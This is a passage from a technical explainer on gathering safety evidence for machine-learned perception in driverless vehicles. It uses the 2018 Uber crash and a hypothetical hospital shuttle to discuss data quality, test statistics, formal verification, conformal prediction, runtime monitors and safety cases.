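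A pilot like this is a good way to catch a very dangerous system while limiting the harm. It wouldn't reliably catch one that crashed 50% more often than human drivers, because six crashes instead of four could easily be chance. It would also expose the public to a system with no driverless record, so before the first mile the regulator would need good reasons to expect the system to be safe.

The shuttle's maker has an even harder problem because one shuttle, at 150 miles a day, would take more than 13 years to drive the 740,000 crash-free miles needed to rule out a worse crash rate than human drivers have. The maker could use another fleet's record only if that fleet had the same driving system and drove in similar conditions. Otherwise, the authority will have to decide from the shuttle's tests, the evidence about its perception and the safety case.

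## Gathering evidence that learned perception is good enough

An assessor can't determine from a self-driving shuttle's perception code whether the shuttle will brake for a pedestrian. With ordinary safety software, engineers write a requirement, such as "keep the brake on while a door is open", link it to specific lines of code and test those lines. If a test fails, they know which lines to check.

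*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people want from learned perception software and the requirements they write down. People know what a pedestrian is, but a written definition has to settle whether the word covers a child on a scooter, a worker halfway out of a manhole or someone pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car failed to recognise in 2018.

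### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself with one safety operator aboard hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the driving system had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
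|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system reported no sensor faults, and it detected something 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

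The car therefore lost 4.4 seconds between detecting her and recognising the emergency. It lost another second because Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking in case of a false alarm. The car was already too close to stop at its braking limit of 7 m/s², but braking at that rate without the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

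Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. The hazard was well known, but this experience hadn't led Uber to fix the flaw.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version correctly classified Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence that the software would recognise other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what it had to recognise in this case.

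Developers also have guidance written for machine learning. The AMLAS method came out in 2021, and in 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. ISO presented it to the UN forum's AI group in October 2025, according to the document list at GlobalAutoRegs. The forum's draft reference document lists risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use.

### Turning a hazard into a requirement for the model

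AMLAS, developed at the University of York, divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and an argument for the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the full process yields 34 pieces of evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a similar life cycle and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

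Hawkins and colleagues give an example of turning a requirement for the perception system into more precise requirements for the model. The system must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The model must identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose, and must work across the range of lighting in which the car operates.

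A tester can check a requirement to detect pedestrians with 93% accuracy, which makes it much better than a requirement to "detect pedestrians". If accuracy here means the share of people detected, a model that meets the requirement could still miss seven in every hundred. The 93% figure is only an illustration, and it doesn't measure how many people the car would hit.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, go further in linking the model's errors to risk. The researchers, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, derive requirements for software that decides whether a hands-off driving system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Among other things, the software must:

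- be right at least 99% of the time in normal day and night conditions
- make no more than one false classification in ten hours
- keep its accuracy within 2% across different areas and between wet and dry roads
- request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80

The developer then tests the software, estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85.

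This procedure is sensible, but the percentages in the example can mislead. The software produces a confidence score at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score leads to a classification, 99% accuracy allows at least 1,800 errors in that time, while the next requirement allows one. The 2% limit could also let errors triple, because software that is 99% accurate on dry roads could be 97% accurate on wet ones.

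*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the safety target for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which may not be true for Level 3 systems. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. A developer can therefore follow either method carefully and still test the model against the wrong target.

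### Checking the data and the labels

Because the data take the place of a specification, an assessor needs to examine them as carefully as a specification. AMLAS requires developers to consider four qualities, which for the shuttle might mean the following:

- **Relevance:** the images come from cameras mounted where the shuttle's cameras will be.
- **Completeness:** they cover every kind of light in which the shuttle will run, including street lighting.
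- **Accuracy:** labellers follow one rule for marking the position of someone half hidden by a van.
- **Balance:** the data include enough wheelchair users for a route that ends at a hospital.

Labelling can greatly change the results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists labelling eye images resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Labelling mistakes can also hide a network's failures. If a labeller and the network both overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, the test records no error.

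Another danger is that the test data are too similar to the training data. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, warn against putting neighbouring video frames into both sets, because the network is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. They also describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets for online mapping whose training and test data often cover the same places. Performance dropped significantly when researchers separated the data by location.

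The shuttle is an unusual case because it will always drive the same 3 km, so it is fair to test it on buildings that appear in its training data. The pedestrians in the test should still be new to it, so its developers should at least collect the test data on different days from the training data.

The same paper includes sample requirements that are easy to audit, such as a dataset of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. That requirement doesn't ensure variety, because every image could show an empty road at noon.

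A framework called OASISS, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, looks at what the data contain. According to University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), it has three steps:

1. Check completeness, including conditions outside the ODD that the vehicle is likely to meet. A system for London needs snow in its data even if its developer didn't design it to drive in snow.
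2. Check that the data reflect how often each situation occurs, such as how rainfall varies over time in the area.
3. Let the developer explain why the system is still safe where the data fall short.

The first step is valuable because weather can change during a trip. The second helps estimate overall risk, but data that match real frequencies contain very few rare dangers, so developers also need a separate test set of difficult cases. The third gives developers reasonable flexibility, but it relies on assessors who can recognise a poor justification. According to a proposal summarised at GlobalAutoRegs, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development.

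Developers should also keep training records that identify the data, settings and software behind each version of the network. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers link every safety requirement for the model to the matching data requirements, in both directions. This is the closest replacement for tracing a requirement to lines of code, but it is weaker. The records can show that the training data included 5,000 pedestrians at night, but not that the network learned to detect people in the dark.

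### Why average precision is a poor safety measure

Researchers often rank object detectors by average precision. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for keeping a box finds more objects but usually adds false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds in a single number.

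That number is useful for comparing detectors, but it gives a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement the same weight as a child 10 metres ahead. Suppose two detectors raise equally few false alarms on a test with 1,000 pedestrians. One misses 60 people, all more than 50 metres away, and would detect them as the shuttle came closer. The other misses only 40, but ten of them are right in front of the shuttle. The second detector would probably score better despite being far more dangerous.

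A safety measure should start from what the vehicle has to do. At 40 km/h, with a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², the shuttle needs about 16 metres to stop. The harm from a late detection depends on the distance the shuttle has left to stop.

| Distance when the shuttle first detects the pedestrian | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 20 m | No collision |
| 14 m | 17 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |
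| 5 m | 40 km/h |

The developer can treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one event and weight a late detection by the harm it would cause. Consecutive misses matter too. Ten missed frames scattered over a minute may do no harm, but at ten frames a second, ten in a row mean the shuttle travels 11 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

The measure also has to cover what the software does after it detects something. Uber's car detected Herzberg in plenty of time to stop, so a test that checked only for detection would have recorded a success. A better test would have checked whether the system had a stable track and a correct predicted path while there was still time to brake.

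Weighted measures take more work. They depend on the vehicle's speed, brakes and planning software, so developers must recalculate the results when any of these changes. Developers also have to count false alarms, because a detector could avoid missing any pedestrians by reporting them everywhere. Uber held back its car's braking because it worried about false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on any single measure can produce a system that meets its criteria but behaves in unintended ways.

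### Weaknesses that an average hides

Suppose the shuttle's test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. The network misses 10% of the wheelchair users and 1% of the others. The overall miss rate is 1.09%, and someone who saw only that figure could not tell that the network misses wheelchair users ten times as often as other pedestrians.

This can happen in any field that uses machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had very high reported accuracy, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Its accuracy for women could have been much lower than the reported figure.

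Developers need separate test results for the people and conditions most likely to cause perception errors. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and a wheelchair changes a person's outline. Darkness reduces the contrast in a camera image. Someone carrying a mattress may not resemble anything in the training data.

Each added type of condition multiplies the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss. Six groups of pedestrians, two light levels, three kinds of weather and four distances make 144 combinations, which would need about 43,000 examples in total. Even then, a 1% miss rate would be far too high for people directly in front of the shuttle.

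Some combinations, such as a wheelchair user at night in heavy rain, are so rare that the developer will probably have to stage or simulate them. The ITF notes that synthetic data can help with rare cases but can also create new biases, for example if every simulated wheelchair has the same design.

### Why 30 million encounters may be needed

Suppose a vehicle encounters, once per mile, a pedestrian it would hit if its perception missed them. If the target is at most one such collision in 10 million miles, the tolerable miss rate is one in 10 million encounters. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent encounters without a miss. A test with 30,000 encounters would take a lot of work to assemble, but even with no misses it could support only a rate of one in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high.

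One dangerous encounter per mile is a pessimistic assumption, because most pedestrians stay out of a vehicle's way. If such encounters happened once every 1,000 miles, the tolerable miss rate would be one in 10,000, and 30,000 dangerous encounters would be enough. But collecting them in ordinary traffic would still take 30 million miles. The developer can drive fewer miles only by staging, simulating or selecting the encounters, and then has to show that they resemble those in ordinary traffic.

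A second sensor can make the target easier to reach. If it detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera misses, the camera's network can miss 100 times as many and still meet the target. This works only if the second sensor does detect the pedestrians the camera misses, and people who are hard for one sensor to detect may also be hard for another.

### Errors that happen together

A network's miss rate per frame is not enough to calculate how often it will miss a pedestrian for a full second, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the network tends to repeat its errors. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the person for a full second would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If the network also misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, the overall miss rate per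 frame rises only to 10.1%, but the chance of missing someone for a full second rises to about one in 1,000, which is ten million times higher.

The same mistake can make a set of sensors look much safer than it is. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss about one pedestrian in 1,000. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that all three will miss the same person only once in a billion encounters. But suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, and each misses only 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor's average is still about one in 1,000, but all three fail together about once in 800,000 encounters. That is 1,250 times as often as the estimate, even though the sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather.

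Developers can look for correlated errors by counting how often the camera and lidar both miss the same person. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the correlation. If the errors were independent, both sensors would miss the same person about once in a million encounters. With the rain in this example, they would do so about 25 times.

Similar encounters also weaken the test itself. If the data come in groups of m related encounters, such as passes along the same street on the same evening, a standard approximation for the number of independent encounters they are worth is

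n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 30 million encounters are worth only about 2.8 million. They would support a miss rate of roughly one in 900,000 instead of one in 10 million. Estimating ρ for very rare misses is difficult, so a developer should vary the streets, days and people as much as possible instead of relying on the correction.

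### Learning from the remaining errors

After testing, the team looks for the cause of each remaining miss, which might be a gap in the data, a wrong label or a limit of the sensor. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend analysing datasets with methods that safety engineers already use. One is to apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong", which could lead the team to notice that the dataset has no pedestrians at night. Another is to start from a collision and work backwards to the missing data that could have caused it.

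Many companies then add the failures to the training data and train the network again. This improves the network, but passing those cases afterwards is weak evidence that it will handle new ones. AMLAS therefore calls for verification data that the team does not use during development. The cycle also depends on a person or tool noticing the miss, so a pedestrian whom both the network and the labellers overlooked never gets into the new training data.

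Constant retraining can also make the written requirements out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about perception systems for cars. They identified cases of "semantic drift", in which the documented requirements no longer match what the software does. They also found that frequent updates create a backlog of testing. When a new lidar has a different range or resolution, teams may also need to recalibrate the software that combines its data with the cameras' data, and they sometimes postpone this.

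The study covers only 16 people, mostly connected to the Swedish car industry, and doesn't measure how any vehicle performed, so it can't establish how common these problems are. But two of the interviews show an important difference in how engineers judge an update. A machine learning engineer said that a decline in performance should be "justified by an improvement somewhere else", while a solution architect described calculating accuracy in each scenario and using the worst result.

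An update that detected more cars but fewer wheelchair users might pass under the engineer's approach but fail under the architect's. The architect's approach is better for safety, though it needs enough data in every scenario to tell a real decline from chance. If the shuttle's developers accept a trade-off, they should record who becomes harder to detect and recalculate the collision risk for that group before releasing the update.

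## Proofs, runtime checks and backup systems for learned perception

Few developers could test a perception network on 30 million dangerous encounters, so researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on counting misses. Some try to prove properties of the network mathematically. Others accept that it will make errors and try to limit the harm or catch them while the vehicle is driving. Each method gives a guarantee only under certain assumptions, and an assessor has to decide whether they hold on the street.

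### Proving that small changes don't matter

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. For neural networks, the usual property is local robustness. Take an image x and a small distance e. The network f is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than e.

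If pixel values run from 0 to 1, e = 1/255 lets each value go up or down by one brightness step.

Nobody can test all these images one by one, so verification tools calculate with ranges. In a method called bound propagation, the tool starts with the range of each pixel value, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues through the layers to the output. If the entire range of the pedestrian score is above the detection threshold, this proves that the network detects the pedestrian in every one of these images.

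The ranges can be too wide for a proof. Suppose the brightness difference d between two pixels can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. A neuron outputs d if d is positive and 0 otherwise. The pedestrian score is 0.1 − d plus the neuron's output, and a score above zero counts as a detection. If the tool takes the worst value of each part separately, it gets 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.1, so it can't rule out a miss. But those values can't occur together, because the neuron outputs 0.2 when d is 0.2. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If d is positive, the score is exactly 0.1, and otherwise it is at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds. This technique is called branch and bound, and each split can double the number of cases.

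Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far 13 tools got in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | 18 of 18 | 0 |
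| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0 of 45 | 36 |

VGG16 has 138 million parameters (adjustable values) and the vision transformers only about 70,000, so size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. Some of the VGG16 tests changed only a single pixel. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that benchmark leaves out most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

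The traffic-sign result is the least encouraging for driving. No tool proved any of the 45 cases, and in 36 of them the winning tool found a change within the allowed distance that altered the network's answer.

Driving models can also be far larger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGG16, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. *LipSSD* (2026) states that formal verification of object detectors cannot yet be applied to large models and datasets.

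Assessors would also have to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked separately, which would suit certification much better than relying on a tool's result alone.

### Why a robust network can still miss a pedestrian

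A network is robust if small changes to an image do not change its answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, a tool might prove that it also misses her after every such change. Developers therefore still need labelled test data to check whether the original answer was right.

Each proof also covers only images very close to one sample. When a pedestrian moves, many pixels change by much more than one brightness step, so the next camera frame is probably outside the proven set. A larger e doesn't solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce. A network could then fail the proof because of images it will never receive.

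Their alternative is a set of images that follows one physical change. They rendered the same simulated view in clear weather and in fog, then blended the two images using a number s, from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. A tool calculated how far the steering could drift for any value of s. They did the same for night and low sun, using four small networks that turn camera images directly into steering.

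On one road, a network trained only in clear weather had a steering drift of 69% of the permitted amount in full-strength fog, but 101% at a lower strength (s = 0.41). Under low sun, the drift was 37% of the permitted amount at full strength and 187% at s = 0.60. Checking only at full strength would have missed both violations.

The simulated car left its lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun. The calculated drift was within the limit at full strength, so the violations at intermediate strength can't fully explain the failures. Blending a clear image with a foggy one also may not produce an image that looks like thin fog. The approach is still more useful for certification than arbitrary pixel changes, because an assessor can relate fog and low sun to the operational design domain (ODD).

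### Perception contracts

Engineers can set a limit, called a perception contract, on how wrong the network's output may be, and prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error is within that limit. They can do this without proving anything about the network itself.

The shuttle between the railway station and the hospital needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If its perception never overestimates a pedestrian's distance by more than 2 metres, the shuttle can stop in time by reacting when the measured distance is 18 metres.

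A contract has two conditions. Conformance means the network's output stays within the stated limits in every state and environment the contract covers. Correctness means the vehicle stays in a set of safe states for any output within those limits. Engineers can prove correctness from the control software and the equations of motion, but they usually have to test conformance on data.

Contracts can also help set an ODD. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used them to find conditions in which an aircraft could land safely using learned perception, and conditions that might make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

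A vehicle has no access to the true distance while driving, so it can't check whether the contract holds. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. The method estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller assumes the most dangerous one. For example, if the network's estimate of the distance to a car ahead is 30 metres and the true distance could be 24 to 33 metres, the controller uses 24.

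This provably keeps the vehicle safe under three assumptions: the controller is safe with perfect perception, the estimated range always includes the true state, and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

They then tested the method in a simulator, with a vehicle that kept its lane behind another car. The vehicle used one network to detect the car ahead and another to detect the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them with fog and rain.

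With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all 54 scenarios. With learned perception, it hit the other car or left its lane in all 45 scenarios without clear skies, but in none of the 9 with clear skies. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the journey time. In the other 12, the estimated range did not always include the true state, so the proof's assumption failed.

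That is a large improvement for a method that learned its ranges from only 5,000 examples. But on new data the range included the true state just 91.2% of the time, far below what a driverless vehicle needs. The correction also requires a reported position, so it can't help if the shuttle's network doesn't report a pedestrian at all.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) identifies another weakness: a contract can't be used to quantify safety when perception violates it. The paper's method instead uses the probability of each perception output. In its example, an aircraft taxiing system, perception performed very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a single average would have been misleading.

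### Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction provides an error limit with a known probability, and it works with any network. The standard procedure, which *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out, has three steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network wasn't trained on, and measure its error on each.
2. Choose a tolerated failure rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
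3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. The kth error is the limit, q.

The guarantee is then

P(error on a new example ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the shuttle's developers use 999 pedestrians and tolerate a 1% failure rate. Then k is 990. If the 990th smallest distance error is 1.8 metres, the error for a new pedestrian has at least a 99% chance of being 1.8 metres or less. The developers could use this limit in a perception contract.

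Guaranteeing a failure rate low enough for pedestrians in the shuttle's path takes much more data. A rate of one in 10 million requires at least 9,999,999 examples, because with fewer, k would be larger than n. The guarantee also covers only one new example at a time. At ten frames a second, the shuttle processes 100 frames in ten seconds, and a 1% chance of failure for each adds up to 100%. Without more information about how the errors are related, the developers would have no guarantee that the limit holds throughout those ten seconds.

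The probability is an average, like an overall miss rate, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. A 99% guarantee could still fail for every wheelchair user.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new example comes from the same conditions as the examples the developers set aside. If they collected those examples in summer, the 1.8-metre limit may fail much more often in November rain. In one experiment in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method missed its target in some test environments. A variant built for the worst case met the target in all of them but was far too cautious. With an overly wide error limit, a shuttle might keep braking for people nowhere near its path.

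Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used unlabelled data from the new conditions to reduce the loss of coverage, but their predictions became less precise.

Some evidence suggests that coverage can hold in a new place. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicted pedestrians' paths in five scenes that were new to the model, with average coverage of 90.9% against a target of 90%. But the researchers used half the test data from each new scene to recalibrate the limit. The shuttle's developers could do this before opening a new route, but not when a rainstorm starts halfway through a trip.

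### Detecting unfamiliar input

A vehicle can also try to detect when conditions have changed by looking for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data developers used to train and test its network. A monitor compares new inputs, or the network's internal signals, with that data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a vital but only partial form of monitoring, because a vehicle must also check, for example, its sensor data and whether the network responds on time.

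A monitor can fail by missing unfamiliar input or by raising false alarms, and making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures how long a monitor takes to detect a change and how long it runs between false alarms.

A monitor needs a high detection rate and a very low false alarm rate. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. At ten frames a second, the shuttle would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, a million frames would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. To have only one false alarm in a ten-hour day, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one frame in 360,000. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row could reduce false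 alarms, but it would delay the response. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 5.6 metres in half a second, the time it takes to process five frames.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss some perception errors, because a network can be wrong about familiar input. It may miss someone in an ordinary coat even if it detects someone in a strange costume. *TRIM* (2026) notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, and so no confidence score to signal the error. Instead of relying on those scores, *TRIM* monitors signals inside a lidar detector over time. Earlier research found that the detector's first layers gave better warnings than its last ones because they keep more spatial detail.

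### Independent checks and safe stops

A backup could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the main perception system misses one dangerous pedestrian in 10,000, and a separate collision check misses one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 10 million encounters. Supporting the first rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss and supporting the second takes about 3,000, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million.

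But tests that small can't show that the failures are independent. Different kinds of sensors tend to have different weaknesses, but bad weather can make them fail together, and they may rely on the same computer, power supply or faulty map.

The simplest collision check brakes if lidar detects a solid object in the shuttle's path within stopping distance, without trying to recognise what the object is. Engineers can specify this rule and verify the code in the ordinary way. It would work for a person pushing a bicycle, however the main network classified her. But spray can look like an object, and the check won't brake for a pedestrian on the kerb because she isn't in the path yet. If she stepped out 10 metres ahead, the shuttle would still hit her at about 30 km/h.

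More sophisticated checks can anticipate such movements but are harder to verify. Waymo (2026) says that a separate AI-based safety system checks its cars' planned paths. Such a system may handle complicated traffic better than a simple rule, but the assessor must then judge a second learned system. If both systems learned from similar data, they could also fail in similar situations.

NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a "safety-certified" perception and planning system. An assessor would need to know which system controls the vehicle when the two disagree. A backup also has to be switched on. Uber had disabled the Volvo emergency braking before its 2018 crash.

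When a check raises an alarm, the vehicle may have to stop, which can be dangerous. A shuttle that stops on a quiet street may only cause a delay, but a truck that stops in a motorway lane could cause a serious crash. Pulling over is usually safer, but the vehicle has to find a clear space, and its perception may have failed. False alarms add to the risk by causing unnecessary stops. In a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, one false alarm per shuttle per day would cause 1,000 unnecessary stops daily.

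In town, slowing down is often a better first response, because the shuttle then needs less distance to stop if the alarm continues.

### End-to-end models

Several of these methods need a perception output. A contract about a pedestrian's distance can't be applied to a network that turns pixels into steering without reporting a distance. Conformal prediction could bound how far the steering differs from a human driver's, but two quite different paths may both be safe. A monitor can still flag unfamiliar images, but it can't identify which pedestrian the network didn't account for.

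Formal verification is less affected, because a limit on steering is easy to write down. Ghalan and colleagues verified end-to-end networks, but these only steered, and the largest had only about 102,000 neurons. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that formal verification of end-to-end driving systems is much less developed than benchmark testing. It suggests adding runtime checks that monitor or restrict the learned planner. A collision check can do this without using any information about how the network works, but it needs its own perception.

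Developers have reasons to accept these drawbacks. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that a modular system was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best AI models "still hallucinate", according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but such a system is hard to check.

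Some developers instead offer a written explanation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super produces a reasoning trace along with each planned path, which the company says can help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. For example, a trace that omits a cyclist suggests that the failure began in perception. But the same model produces both the trace and the path, and it could include the cyclist in the trace and still plan a path that hits them. Traces therefore seem useful for debugging but weak as evidence for certification, unless the developer shows that they reliably match what the vehicle does.

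Researchers are also investigating what these networks have learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied a planner trained without labelled intermediate outputs and extracted internal features that were useful for changing and improving its behaviour. If researchers found a feature that responded to cyclists, an assessor could test whether it was active whenever a cyclist was present. That would restore something like a perception output, though the assessor would again rely on a sample of scenes.

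### Can anyone verify learned perception?

The argument that verification is possible relies on a weaker standard than proof that a part will never fail. Engineers verify brakes by measuring how often hoses burst, adding a second brake circuit and showing that the car can stop with either circuit. The shuttle's developers could similarly measure perception errors on the 3 km route, prove that the controller is safe when errors stay within a stated limit, and add an independent check for larger errors. Demanding a complete proof for perception would be unfair because no other part of the vehicle has one.

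The case against is that a network's errors are much less predictable than a hose's. Hoses fail for physical reasons that stay much the same from year to year, so past failure rates are a good guide. Perception errors depend on what appears in the street, and nobody can list everything that might. Miao and colleagues' proof was valid, but their corrected vehicle still failed in 12 scenarios because one of the proof's assumptions didn't hold. An assessor most needs to know whether such assumptions will hold in traffic, and no proof about the software can establish that.

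The restricted kind of verification still seems useful, as long as the applicant states its conditions. The shuttle's maker might claim that, in dry daylight on this route, its perception system either misses a pedestrian or overestimates their distance by more than 2 metres for no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. It might also claim that the shuttle can stop safely whenever the overestimate is 2 metres or less. An authority could examine the evidence for these claims and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could do very little with a bare statement that the perception system was "formally verified".

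## Building the safety case and having it judged

By the time the shuttle's maker applies for approval, it has track results, simulations, error rates for its perception network and perhaps a proof about its braking. In the safety case, it has to explain why this evidence shows that the shuttle is safe enough to run without a driver. The maker starts with one claim about the whole vehicle and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It also writes down its assumptions and known gaps.

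### From the whole shuttle to a pedestrian at night

One branch of the shuttle's safety case might run like this:

1. The shuttle is free of unreasonable risk on its route, within its operational design domain (ODD).
2. It hits a pedestrian because of a perception failure no more than once in 10 million miles.
3. It meets that limit at night under street lights, as well as by day.
4. At night, its sensors together miss no more than one in 10 million pedestrians in its path. (The team assumes at most one such pedestrian per mile.)
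5. The camera network misses no more than one of these pedestrians in 10,000, and a separate lidar check misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people the network missed.

The evidence is weakest for the lidar check. The team can stage enough night-time encounters to test the camera network, but testing the lidar claim directly would take about 3,000 people whom the network had missed. At one miss in 10,000, finding them would take 30 million encounters. The team will probably test the lidar on ordinary pedestrians instead and assume that the result also holds for people the network misses. But a black coat at night can hide someone from both sensors. If the lidar missed one in ten of the people the network missed, the shuttle would fail to detect one pedestrian in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit.

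The best-documented public examples don't help with this branch because they cover only daytime. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes a complete safety case for pedestrian emergency braking in a simulator. Its perception component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, and the requirements leave out people sitting or lying on the road. The researchers also relied on a driver who could brake if the system missed someone. A driverless shuttle has no driver to do this, so its maker couldn't reuse the 7% limit.

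### Linking missed frames to crashes

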